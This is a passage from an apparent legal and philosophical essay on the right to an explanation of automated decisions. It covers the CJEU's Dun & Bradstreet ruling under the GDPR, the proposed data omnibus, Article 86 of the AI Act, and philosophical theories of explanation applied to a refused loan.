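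That decision became final, but CK still received nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her application on the ground that the company had done enough, although Dun & Bradstreet had sent no further information since the ruling. She then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list contained:

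- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

To let CK check all this, the expert wanted the company to add a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had reason to check, because the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

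The Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU in February 2022. It asked what makes information "meaningful", whether the information must be good enough for someone to contest a decision in a "real, profound and promising way", and whether the recipient must be able to verify that the explanation is true. It also asked what happens when an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could exclude access by law in such cases. The CJEU suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA, and ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria.

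### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU started with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which varies between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish for significant information. The German and English words can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. It treated "logic" similarly. The Czech version refers to procedure and the Polish to principles, and the ruling uses both words.

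The CJEU gave even more weight to the purpose of the right. It held that, for automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) exists mainly so that people can effectively express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). They can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Read with recital 71, the article therefore gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced.

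The CJEU agreed with Selbst and Powles that the right covers the result, and reasoned much as they did. It used the right to contest to determine what information must be given, and used the recital to interpret a binding article. It did not discuss the drafting history that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had relied on. It agreed with them that Articles 13, 14 and 15 should be read together, but did not conclude that Article 15 is limited to what a controller can say in advance. Their warning about scope still applies, because the ruling concerns only decisions within Article 22(1).

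The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using a person's data to reach a specific result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. A controller cannot avoid this duty by claiming that its system is too complex.

The CJEU said that sending the applicant a complex formula or an algorithm does not discharge the duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank that sent her 40 pages of model documentation would therefore still have breached Article 15. The expert's list for CK is a poor template because it included the formula. The court did not say that a formula must always stay secret, but it quoted the authorities' guidelines, under which controllers do not necessarily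 have to disclose the full algorithm.

The CJEU suggested that, for profiling such as CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "With no missed payments in the past year, you would have got the contract." The CJEU said only that the national court "could" accept such an explanation, among other possibilities. A counterfactual probably isn't enough on its own, because the judgment requires that CK can understand which data the company used, and she would not learn from a sentence about missed payments that her address and sex also went into the score.

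The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, which means it must match what the system did. Dun & Bradstreet had fallen short on this point. The CJEU held that CK could demand access to the real credit profile the operator had relied on. If that profile differed from the favourable result the company had sent her, the company also had to explain the difference.

Faithfulness and brevity can conflict, though, because a short account of a complex model always leaves something out. The judgment does not specify what a controller may omit. Suppose missed payments account for half of the gap between an applicant's score and the bank's threshold, and thirty small factors account for the rest. A letter that mentions only the missed payments is easy to understand but explains only half of the gap. Its lawfulness depends on whether the other factors would have helped her contest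 the decision, and the bank has to judge that before she has seen them.

The judgment also gives her few ways to check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if controllers could supply false information unnoticed. The CJEU replied that people can check the accuracy of their own data through the general right of access. This would reveal a wrong address or an invented default, but not that the bank had described a simpler model than the one it uses. To find that out, she would have to involve the data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs.

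### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy from the beginning. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a credit model can easily qualify. If everyone knew them, competitors could copy the model and applicants could adjust their behaviour to it.

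The CJEU requires secrecy to be weighed against the right to an explanation. Recital 63 of the GDPR protects trade secrets but adds that this protection must not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all. A controller that considers part of an explanation secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must therefore give the disputed information to the competent data protection authority or court. The authority or court weighs the interests in the individual case and decides whether the affected person may see all or only part of the information.

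This takes the final decision away from the company that benefits from secrecy. It also made paragraph 4(6) of Austria's data protection law inapplicable. That provision excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that a member state cannot fix the result of the balancing in advance. The same reasoning should apply to the refused loan, where the secrets belong to the software company, so the bank could not deny the applicant access simply by citing a confidentiality clause in its contract.

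The procedure still burdens her. If a company claims secrecy, a letter is no longer enough and the matter goes to an authority or a court, which can take a long time, as CK's case shows. She also has to argue for disclosure of something she hasn't seen. The Vienna court had asked what rights a person should have when such a "black box" is created. The CJEU gave the fairly general answer that a court may order only as much disclosure as the effective enjoyment of her rights requires.

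The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the underlying dispute to the national court. CK's case therefore returned to Vienna, where the Administrative Court had to determine exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must give her. In SCHUFA, the CJEU likewise left the German court to establish how the lender had used the score and whether German law on scoring met the conditions of Article 22, about which the CJEU had expressed serious doubts.

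### What the data omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the data omnibus, a proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws. *Digital Omnibus Report V3* (2026), from noyb, a privacy organisation that often litigates over the GDPR, compares the proposal with existing law. The proposal would affect explanations mainly through Article 12, which governs how people exercise their rights, and Article 22.

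Article 12(5) already lets a controller refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request or charge a fee for it. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, marks changes to a Commission proposal that would have gone further. The proposal would have treated access requests as abusive when people make them for purposes other than protecting their data. It would also have counted very broad requests as excessive and required less proof from controllers that a request was excessive.

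The Commission's wording would have changed the law considerably. In October 2023 the CJEU held that patients need not give reasons when they ask for a first copy of their medical records, even if they want it to sue their doctor. The Amsterdam court had rejected Uber's claim that the drivers abused their rights. Under the Commission's wording, Uber could have argued that the drivers wanted better pay and their jobs back, neither of which is a data protection purpose. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, objects that the changes to Article 12 would make it harder for people to get their own data.

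Member states softened this part. Some of them wanted to let controllers refuse a request on "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was abusive. The Council presidency objected in a note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), arguing that a lower burden of proof would affect people's rights, depart from recent CJEU case law and cause more disputes. Under the draft of 22 June, a request counts as excessive if the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention.

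The draft added examples of its own, however, including a request made solely to obtain compensation for an alleged infringement and the use of a right intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure. An applicant who asks how the bank scored her because she is considering a lawsuit shouldn't fall under either, since gathering evidence does not harm a procedure. But the bank could use the examples to argue for delay. They also fit poorly with the CJEU's case law, under which access is meant to support other rights, including the right to go to court and the right to compensation.

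A new exemption from Article 13 would matter less here. It would cover simple relationships that involve little data, such as that between a craftsman and a client. The June draft excludes employment from the exemption, and credit scoring would hardly qualify. People affected by the exemption could still request the information under Article 15.

The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule allowing such decisions under certain conditions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticises this as a move away from a general ban. The conditions would have stayed much the same, so the new structure might have changed less than its critics feared. A second, more concrete change would let a decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Loan applicants could then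 no longer argue that an automated refusal is unnecessary because banks granted loans for centuries without automated scoring.

*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed that the Council's first compromise appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* still warned of "dangerous risks" elsewhere in the package. The June draft describes Article 22 as a right again but keeps the clarification about necessity. It adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. If the clarification leads to more automated decisions, more decisions will also fall within the right to an explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) is tied to Article 22.

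The Council agreed its final mandate (ST 14756/26) on 21 October 2026, after four more months of negotiation. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the mandate keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and deals at length with AI training, cookies and cyber incident reporting. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first.

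Trade unions also complain about the lack of a full impact assessment. Turki describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute which concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. By contrast, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, accuses the Council of retreating from simplification in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* and calls this a step in entirely the wrong direction.

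Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, which largely preserves safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 on the GDPR and electronic privacy alone. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Three-way talks with the Council and the Commission can begin only then, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline set by its heads of state and government. Meanwhile, the applicant can rely on the current Articles 12, 15 and 22.

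## The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act can also cover decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must give an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" on these conditions:

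- the deployer has taken a decision to which she is subject;
- it did so "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects or affects her similarly significantly;
- she considers that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

### A recruiter who reads a ranking

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. An AI system ranks them, and a recruiter reads the ranking and decides whom to interview. If the recruiter really weighs each file, the decision is not solely automated, and the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply. Whether Article 86 applies depends on how much the ranking must influence the decision for it to be made "on the basis of" the ranking.

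Recital 171 describes decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. According to *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's consumer ministry by Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), the legal commentators Feiler and Forgó take this to exclude decisions that a system only partly prepares. Hospes and colleagues disagree, because a recital cannot override an article. In their view, Article 86 applies even to a fully human decision if the output was relevant and played more than a subordinate role. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (Nizioł, 2025) also interprets Article 86 as covering partly automated decisions.

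The wider reading seems better. One reason, which AlgoSoc gives, is that the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision. This suggests that the role can vary, from advising a human to determining the result. The argument about recitals is weaker, because EU courts use recitals to clarify open wording, and "on the basis of" is fairly open. Hospes and colleagues themselves rely on recital 171 when they argue that only negative effects count.

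If the recruiter opened only the first 20 files, the employer rejected the applicant in 140th place on the basis of the ranking, on either reading. If the recruiter read all 200 files and used the ranking only to choose between two close candidates, the one who was rejected has a good claim and the other applicants probably have none. The hardest case is a recruiter who read everything, saw the ranking and sincerely believes that it made no difference. An applicant can hardly disprove this, because she would need to know the system's role to show that she has a right to be told about it.

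BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes, as a partial solution, that deployers that believe they owe no explanation should have to give a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed period. The Act does not require this, but the employer would then at least have to state in writing that the ranking played no part, which its logs might disprove.

### Who decides, and who is affected

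Article 86 applies to decisions "taken by the deployer", which is a problem when one organisation runs the system and another makes the decision. Suppose a mobile phone company buys a customer's score from a credit agency and refuses her a contract. The agency is the deployer, but the phone company made the decision. Read literally, Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation from either of them.

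Hospes and colleagues think she can probably turn to the agency, because a score can itself be a decision that prepares the final one, much as the CJEU held in SCHUFA. She could use her right of access under the GDPR to identify the agency. This would only partly close the gap, because the agency may not know what else the phone company considered. It can explain the score but can say little about the score's role in the refusal.

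EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a similar problem in a Bulgarian court case between two insurers. The court's expert prepared a report with software that produces automated results or uses elements of AI. The court asked the CJEU whether such software falls under point 8 of Annex III, which covers systems that assist judicial authorities in interpreting facts and law. On a literal reading it probably does not, because an expert is not a judicial authority. EU Law Radar suggests borrowing the test from SCHUFA and asking whether the court "draws strongly" on the software's output.

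Both parties to that dispute are companies, and lawyers disagree about whether a company can be an "affected person". Nizioł includes companies, and Hospes and colleagues recommend doing so. Article 86 refers to a person, whereas Article 26(11), on notices, refers to natural persons. But Article 85 expressly mentions legal persons, so the legislature could have done the same in Article 86. Hospes and colleagues give the example of a small company that needs a loan to survive and is refused one because of an AI score. However, point 5(b) of Annex III covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons, so this company would have no claim even if Article 86 protected companies.

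### Which systems count

A system that falls under one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) is not high-risk, so Article 86 does not apply to it. AlgoSoc lists four kinds of task, and hiring software could perform all of them:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format;
- improving the result of completed human work, such as polishing a rejection letter that the recruiter has drafted;
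- detecting patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, such as flagging that a recruiter has become stricter, as long as the system does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review;
- a preparatory task, such as translating CVs.

A system that ranks applicants by expected performance doesn't qualify for an exception, because it profiles them, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The exception for preparatory tasks is harder to apply. A tool that only extracts years of experience from each CV looks preparatory, but if it misses three years of an applicant's experience and the recruiter filters by the extracted total, the error decides the result.

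The provider is the first to judge whether an exception applies. AlgoSoc and Nizioł both warn that a provider that wrongly claims an exception also takes away the affected person's right to an explanation. She would not receive the notice under Article 26(11) either, so she might never think to ask for an explanation. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. Such guidelines can give providers examples to compare their systems with, but cannot change what Article 6 requires.

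Article 86(2) also allows exceptions and restrictions under Union law, or under national law that complies with it. *The Right to Explanation* defends such limits for algorithms that select taxpayers for audits or support counter-terrorism, where an explanation could reveal information that the public has an interest in keeping secret.

### An effect that the person considers adverse

The phrase "legal effects or similarly significantly affects" comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, and courts will probably interpret it the same way. A decision has a legal effect if it creates, changes or ends a person's legal position, as a dismissal does. Rejecting a job application changes no existing contract but can affect the applicant just as much.

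Under the Act, the person must also "consider" the impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. Nizioł concludes that the affected person makes this assessment herself. Because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers so much, Article 86 could then apply to almost every decision a deployer makes with a high-risk system. This goes a little too far, because "they consider" relates only to whether the impact is adverse. The decision must still have a legal or similarly significant effect, which a court can judge without asking how the person feels about it.

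It is less clear whether the right covers purely financial harm, such as when a life insurer uses a high-risk system to raise a customer's premium by €8 a month. Parliament's version also covered harm to "socio-economic well-being", but the final Act does not, which suggests that losing money is not enough by itself. Some lawyers nevertheless count certain financial losses as interference with fundamental rights, and Hospes and colleagues think that whether a loss counts probably depends on its kind and size.

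The customer's case is stronger if she suspects that the insurer charged her more because of a disability, since the Charter prohibits discrimination. She shouldn't have to prove the discrimination first, because she needs the explanation to find out whether it happened. The word "consider" supports this, as it makes her own view of the impact the starting point.

Article 86 probably does not cover favourable decisions. *The Right to Explanation* argues that nobody needs an explanation of a result that is exclusively beneficial. But many results are mixed. An applicant who asked for a €10,000 loan and was offered €5,000 can still reasonably consider the decision adverse.

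### What the deployer has to explain

The deployer must explain the AI system's role in reaching the decision and the decision's "main elements". The role is easier to explain. Hospes and colleagues say the deployer should state at what stage it used the system and for what purpose, how much of the decision the system determined, how far a human could have changed the result, and whether anyone did in this case.

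The Act does not define "main elements". Parliament's version required the "main parameters" of the decision and the "related input data". The final text replaced "parameters" with "elements", which is less technical and possibly broader, and dropped the reference to input data. According to Hospes and colleagues, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker thinks Article 86 requires the deployer to say which inputs influenced the output most only if those inputs count as main elements of the decision.

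Hospes and colleagues consider both the data and their weight to be main elements. Under recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which is difficult if it leaves out the facts behind the decision. The weights can also reveal discrimination. But the legislature removed the input data from the text, and a court should give that removal some effect. The deployer probably does not have to disclose all the input data, but it can hardly describe the main elements without naming the facts that mattered most.

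Hospes and colleagues also recommend including the decision's impact on the individual and on society, and a rough description of how the algorithm works. The case for these additions is weaker. Article 86, unlike the GDPR, does not mention the consequences of automated processing, and describing a hiring system's effects on society would not help a rejected applicant much.

The wording also refers to the main elements of the *decision*, which can differ from those of the output. If the recruiter rejected a highly ranked candidate because of a poor reference, the reference is a main element, even though the AI system did not use it. The employer would then have to explain a human reason, which the GDPR's right to an explanation does not require.

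An adequate explanation for the applicant in 140th place might read: "An AI system scored all 200 applications, and our recruiter opened only the 20 with the highest scores. Yours was not among them, mainly because the system found no experience with the accounting software named in our advertisement. The recruiter could have opened other files but did not." This gives her something to contest if her CV did mention the software.

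Hospes and colleagues adopt the legal scholar Gerrit Hornung's formula that the demands on an explanation rise with the seriousness of the expected harm. Under this formula, a deployer might owe more detail to a person refused disability benefits than to one refused a small overdraft.

The Act sets no deadline, form or price for the explanation. Hospes and colleagues recommend applying the GDPR's rules by analogy, so the deployer would normally answer free of charge, in plain language and within a month. Until a court confirms that those rules apply, a deployer that takes three months does not clearly break the law.

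### Whether the GDPR standard carries over

In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. BEUC argues that the same standard applies under Article 86. The CJEU recognised a "right to an explanation", as Article 86 does, and both Article 86 and the provision the court was interpreting, Article 15(1)(h) GDPR, use the word "meaningful". The CJEU also based what the explanation must contain on what the person needs it for.

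The argument from purpose is the strongest, because recital 171 links Article 86 to the exercise of rights in much the same way. The shared word "meaningful" matters less, because the CJEU interpreted it by comparing several language versions of the GDPR and would have to do the same for Article 86.

The requirements that an explanation be concise, intelligible and true should also apply under Article 86, since a false or incomprehensible explanation is neither clear nor meaningful. Dun & Bradstreet concerned an automated assessment, so it offers less guidance on the human part of a decision. It does not show, for example, how fully a recruiter must describe an impression from an interview.

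BEUC wants the explanation to cover the system's purpose, the types of personal data and the specific data used, any other inputs, how the deployer used this information, and how it reached the result. Most of this fits the words "role" and "main elements" in Article 86. But BEUC also wants the explanation to let consumers recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as a missing notice, ineffective human oversight, or biased or poorly validated data. Consumers could then use the explanation to complain to a market surveillance authority.

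This second group of demands is much more ambitious. An honest account of the system's role can reveal poor oversight, for example if the employer admits that nobody opened the file. It will rarely reveal biased training data, because the employer may know little about the data. The provider must describe them in the instructions for use only "when appropriate". BEUC's goal is consistent with the purpose of Article 86, but the text does not clearly oblige a deployer to investigate its supplier for every rejected applicant.

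Two Bulgarian references to the CJEU concern how much technical detail an explanation must include. The first, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025), comes from a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel and a consumer. According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the Sofia court asked whether the consumer can demand an explanation or the algorithm under Article 86(1), and whether a court can order the company to disclose its source code. In the second case, which involves insurers, the court asked whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm, down to elementary calculations.

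According to EU Law Radar, courts could hardly use proprietary software if the CJEU requires full disclosure, but if it does not, the software licence determines how much anyone can explain. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment offers a solution, at least for decisions about individuals, by leaving disputes over secrecy to an authority or court. The CJEU could apply the same solution to Article 86, although the AI Act does not set out such a procedure.

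### When other European rights come first

Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that Union law does not already provide the same right. Four other laws could take precedence, and two of them have only just begun to apply.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, including an explanation of the result | 25 May 2018 |
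| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Restrictions that online hosting services place on users' content or accounts | A statement of reasons, including any use of automated means | 17 February 2024 |
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, and human review | 20 November 2026 |
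| Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), Article 11 | Decisions that a work platform's automated system takes or supports | An explanation, and written reasons for serious decisions | 2 December 2026 |

It is unclear how completely these laws displace Article 86. BEUC reads paragraph 3 strictly, to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR provides an explanation. Hospes and colleagues think that both rights can coexist. The GDPR does not expressly require a controller to explain the system's role, so to that extent Union law does not "otherwise" provide the right in Article 86. The drafting history is an argument against their view, because Parliament's version stated that the right applied independently of Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 of the GDPR, and the legislature replaced that sentence with the present paragraph 3.

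The words "to the extent" support Hospes and colleagues' reading, but the disagreement probably matters less than it seems. When the GDPR's right applies, the system has more or less determined the result, so one sentence is enough to describe its role. Courts are also strengthening the GDPR right. In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket trade secrecy defence and required the company to explain how it weighs each type of data (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*).

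The Consumer Credit Directive changes more for the woman whose bank refused her a loan. It gives her a right to an explanation if the assessment involved automated processing of her personal data, even if the officer did not merely follow the score. The bank must explain the logic and risks of that processing, and its significance for the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the bank to review the assessment and the decision. These rights cover nearly everything that Article 86 offers, so Article 86 will probably add little for ordinary consumer loans. But the directive excludes mortgages and, in general, loans above €100,000, so Article 86 could matter more for people buying a home.

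The new rules are in some ways better for platform workers than Article 86. A platform that suspends a driver's account with the help of an automated system must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the driver asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The drivers who sued Uber over automated dismissals had no such deadlines.

Both directives work through national law, and a person cannot normally enforce the directive itself against a private company. If a member state is late in adopting its law, a loan applicant there may have no enforceable right under the directive. It would be odd if the bank could then avoid Article 86 by arguing that Union law already provides the right. A court could prevent this by reading "provided for" to mean a right that the person can actually use.

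The Digital Services Act rarely overlaps with Article 86, because Annex III does not include ordinary content moderation. Article 86 adds the most in the recruiter's case, because no sectoral law in the table covers ordinary hiring and the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply if the recruiter really makes the decision.

### Whether the right applies yet

Under the amended Article 113, as reproduced by Holistic AI, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and none of the exceptions postpones Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Read on its own, Article 113 means that the right to an explanation already exists. In February 2025, Covington gave the same starting date for Article 86(1). At that time, the classification rules for Annex III systems were also due to apply from 2 August 2026.

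The AI Omnibus separated the dates on which Article 86 and Article 6(2) start to apply. Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, applies only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 arguably doesn't need Article 6(2), because it identifies the systems by referring to Annex III. The legislature also postponed only three sections of Chapter III and did not postpone the chapter on remedies, which contains Article 86.

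But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and until December 2027 no applicable rule makes these systems high-risk. The exceptions in Article 6(3) do not apply yet either. If Article 86 already applied, people could demand explanations of decisions based on minor tools that will fall outside the Act a year from now. The legislature exempted only one provision of Article 6 from the postponement, paragraph 5, which requires the Commission to write classification guidelines. It did not make another exception for the purposes of Article 86, although it could have.

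Article 111(2), which exempts older high-risk systems until their designs change significantly, further weakens the case for an early start. The cut-off is "the date of application of Chapter III", in the wording reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this date has moved with the new deadlines, which means December 2027 for Annex III systems. Every scoring system that banks use today was on the market or in service before then. On this reading, nobody can use Article 86 yet, because Article 111(2) exempts the bank if its system already counts as high-risk, and Article 86 does not cover the system if it doesn't.

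Article 111(2) exempts operators, including deployers, from "this Regulation", not just from its technical requirements. One could reasonably argue that the exemption is meant to spare companies from redesigning old products, and that explaining a decision requires no redesign, but the wording is broader than that purpose.

The exemption could last well beyond December 2027. Recital 177, which the law firm Mishcon reproduces, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An older scoring system may never have had a conformity assessment, so it is hard to say which changes its provider planned.

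Public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 (activeMind.legal, *Article 111*), so a benefits claimant should have the right to an explanation by then, even if the authority's system is old.

The Bulgarian court in the insurers' case also asked whether national courts can refer questions about provisions that do not apply yet, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but continue to have effects. The answer to the second question could matter for an insurance premium that a system sets in November 2027 and the customer pays throughout 2028. Smith argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) that neither Bulgarian case could succeed under Article 86 at that stage, and that both had other structural problems.

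### Fines for refusing to explain

The Act itself sets no fine for a deployer that ignores a request under Article 86. Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but only for breaches of the provisions it lists (Springlex, *Article 99 Penalties*). Hospes and colleagues note that these include deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 86. A bank could therefore face this fine for failing to tell an applicant that it used a high-risk system, but not for refusing to explain the decision to her.

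National law may allow fines for breaches of Article 86. Article 99(1), in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, requires member states to set penalties for operators' infringements of the Act and does not limit this to the listed articles. Each country could decide whether to add its own fine, so a refusal to give an explanation might be punishable in only some member states. A separate rule, Article 100, applies to EU institutions, and Hospes and colleagues read it as covering a wider range of breaches.

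The GDPR is stricter on this point. Data protection authorities can fine a controller up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for refusing someone information under Article 15, including the explanation of an automated decision. A company that uses its scoring system to make a decision without human involvement therefore risks a larger fine for refusing to explain the decision than one whose staff make the final choice.

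## What makes something an explanation

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR defines "explanation". Philosophers of science have argued about the concept since the 1940s, and psychologists have studied which explanations people ask for and accept. Their usual examples are shadows, famines and car crashes, but their theories also apply to the refused loan. The theories have different implications for what the bank should tell the applicant.

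Suppose a bank's scoring system gave a loan applicant 540 points, and the bank lends only to people with 580 or more. Two missed payments lowered her score by 55 points, so without them she would have had 595 and got the loan.

### Deriving the refusal from a rule

The modern debate began with the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes an explanation under this model as a valid argument from true premises to the event being explained. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the argument must be invalid without it. Hempel thought such an argument gives us understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected.

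In Hempel's model, the bank's lending policy can take the place of a law of nature. The bank refuses everyone below 580 points, the applicant has 540, and so the bank refuses her. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, yet she has learned very little. The bank could also derive the 540 points from the scoring formula and her data. That would fit Hempel's model even better, but in Dun & Bradstreet the CJEU held that sending someone a complex formula is not enough.

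Critics also found arguments that meet Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. You can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this explains why the shadow is that long. The same laws let you calculate the pole's height from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, an auditor who finds a refusal letter can infer that the applicant had fewer than 580 points, but the refusal does not explain her score.

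The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the result follows, but the pills made no difference. A bank makes a similar mistake if it answers the applicant with a list of all sixty kinds of data its model takes as input. Her score may follow from the whole list, but she can't tell which items lowered it and which made no difference.

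### Causes, and which of them to mention

Salmon argued that an explanation has to cite causes. The flagpole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Lewis developed this into a general account in *Causal Explanation*, where he argued that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. That history is always enormous. A car crash may result from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with causes of its own. People who pick out different factors as "the cause" need not disagree, because one may be looking for the factor that is easiest to fix and another for the one that deserves the blame.

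The refusal has a long causal history too. The applicant missed two payments, perhaps because she was ill. The software company trained its model on a particular group of past borrowers, the bank set the minimum at 580, and the loan officer followed the score. The applicant, a regulator and the company's engineers could each explain the refusal by a different one of these causes, and all be right.

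Lewis counts many kinds of information as explanatory, including information about what is *not* in the causal history. "Your nationality played no part" would therefore be informative, if true. Even a doctor who says that opium has a "dormitive virtue" conveys that the patient fell asleep because of the opium itself and not because somebody secretly added another drug. A letter that cites "insufficient creditworthiness" conveys about as little, since it suggests only that the refusal was not a clerical error, such as a lost file. Lewis did not claim that all such information is equally valuable, and the law clearly requires more than such a letter provides.

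In credit scoring, it is also easy to confuse what causes a refusal with what causes a default. A postcode can lower a score, and so cause a refusal, even if living there has never caused anyone to default. The model can use postcode as long as it correlates with default, and a correlation does little to establish a cause. The bank can therefore truthfully say that the applicant's postcode lowered her score, but it should not imply that living there makes her less able to repay.

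### Why this result rather than another

In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation answers a question, and that the question depends on context. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative, often called the foil. The context also determines what kind of answer is relevant, such as a cause or a purpose.

The applicant could have several foils in mind:

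| Why did the bank refuse her... | Answer |
|---|---|
| rather than give her the loan? | Her two missed payments cost her 55 points. |
| rather than her colleague, who earns the same and also missed two payments? | He has been in his job much longer, which earned him 50 more points. |
| this year, when it lent to her last year with the same score? | The bank raised its minimum from 520 points to 580. |

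All three answers are true, but each answers only its own question. As Lipton shows in *Making a Difference*, to explain a contrast, one has to cite a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. Drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why the famine occurred in India rather than in another country that also had a drought. Similarly, the missed payments can't explain why the bank chose the colleague over the applicant, because the colleague missed two as well.

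Lewis had proposed a looser test, which requires only that the cause of the actual event would not have caused the foil. The applicant's missed payments pass it, since *her* missed payments would never have caused the bank to refuse her colleague. Lipton's test gives the better result here. But he leaves open what to do when two cases differ in several ways, some favouring one outcome and some the other. Two credit files may differ in dozens of ways, so fixing the foil narrows the choice of causes but does not settle it.

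Lipton also suggests that we often compare one person with another as a substitute for comparing the same person with and without the result, since we can't observe what didn't happen. A bank with a scoring model can come close to comparing the same person by deleting the missed payments from the applicant's data and running the model again.

Critics of van Fraassen, including Salmon and Philip Kitcher, objected that he placed no limits on what counts as relevant, so an astrologer could "explain" the time of someone's death by the position of the planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the reply that current science rules out such explanations, but finds the resulting theory rather deflationary. In the loan case, the applicant's interests can sensibly determine which question the bank has to answer, but the answer is true only if it matches what the system did.

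### What people expect from an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, brought this work to computer scientists. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, because he thought that researchers were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations. He highlighted four findings:

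- People ask contrastive questions, even if they leave the foil unspoken.
- They expect one or two causes, selected from many, and their selection is biased.
- They find causes more satisfying than probabilities.
- They treat explaining as a social exchange, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes.

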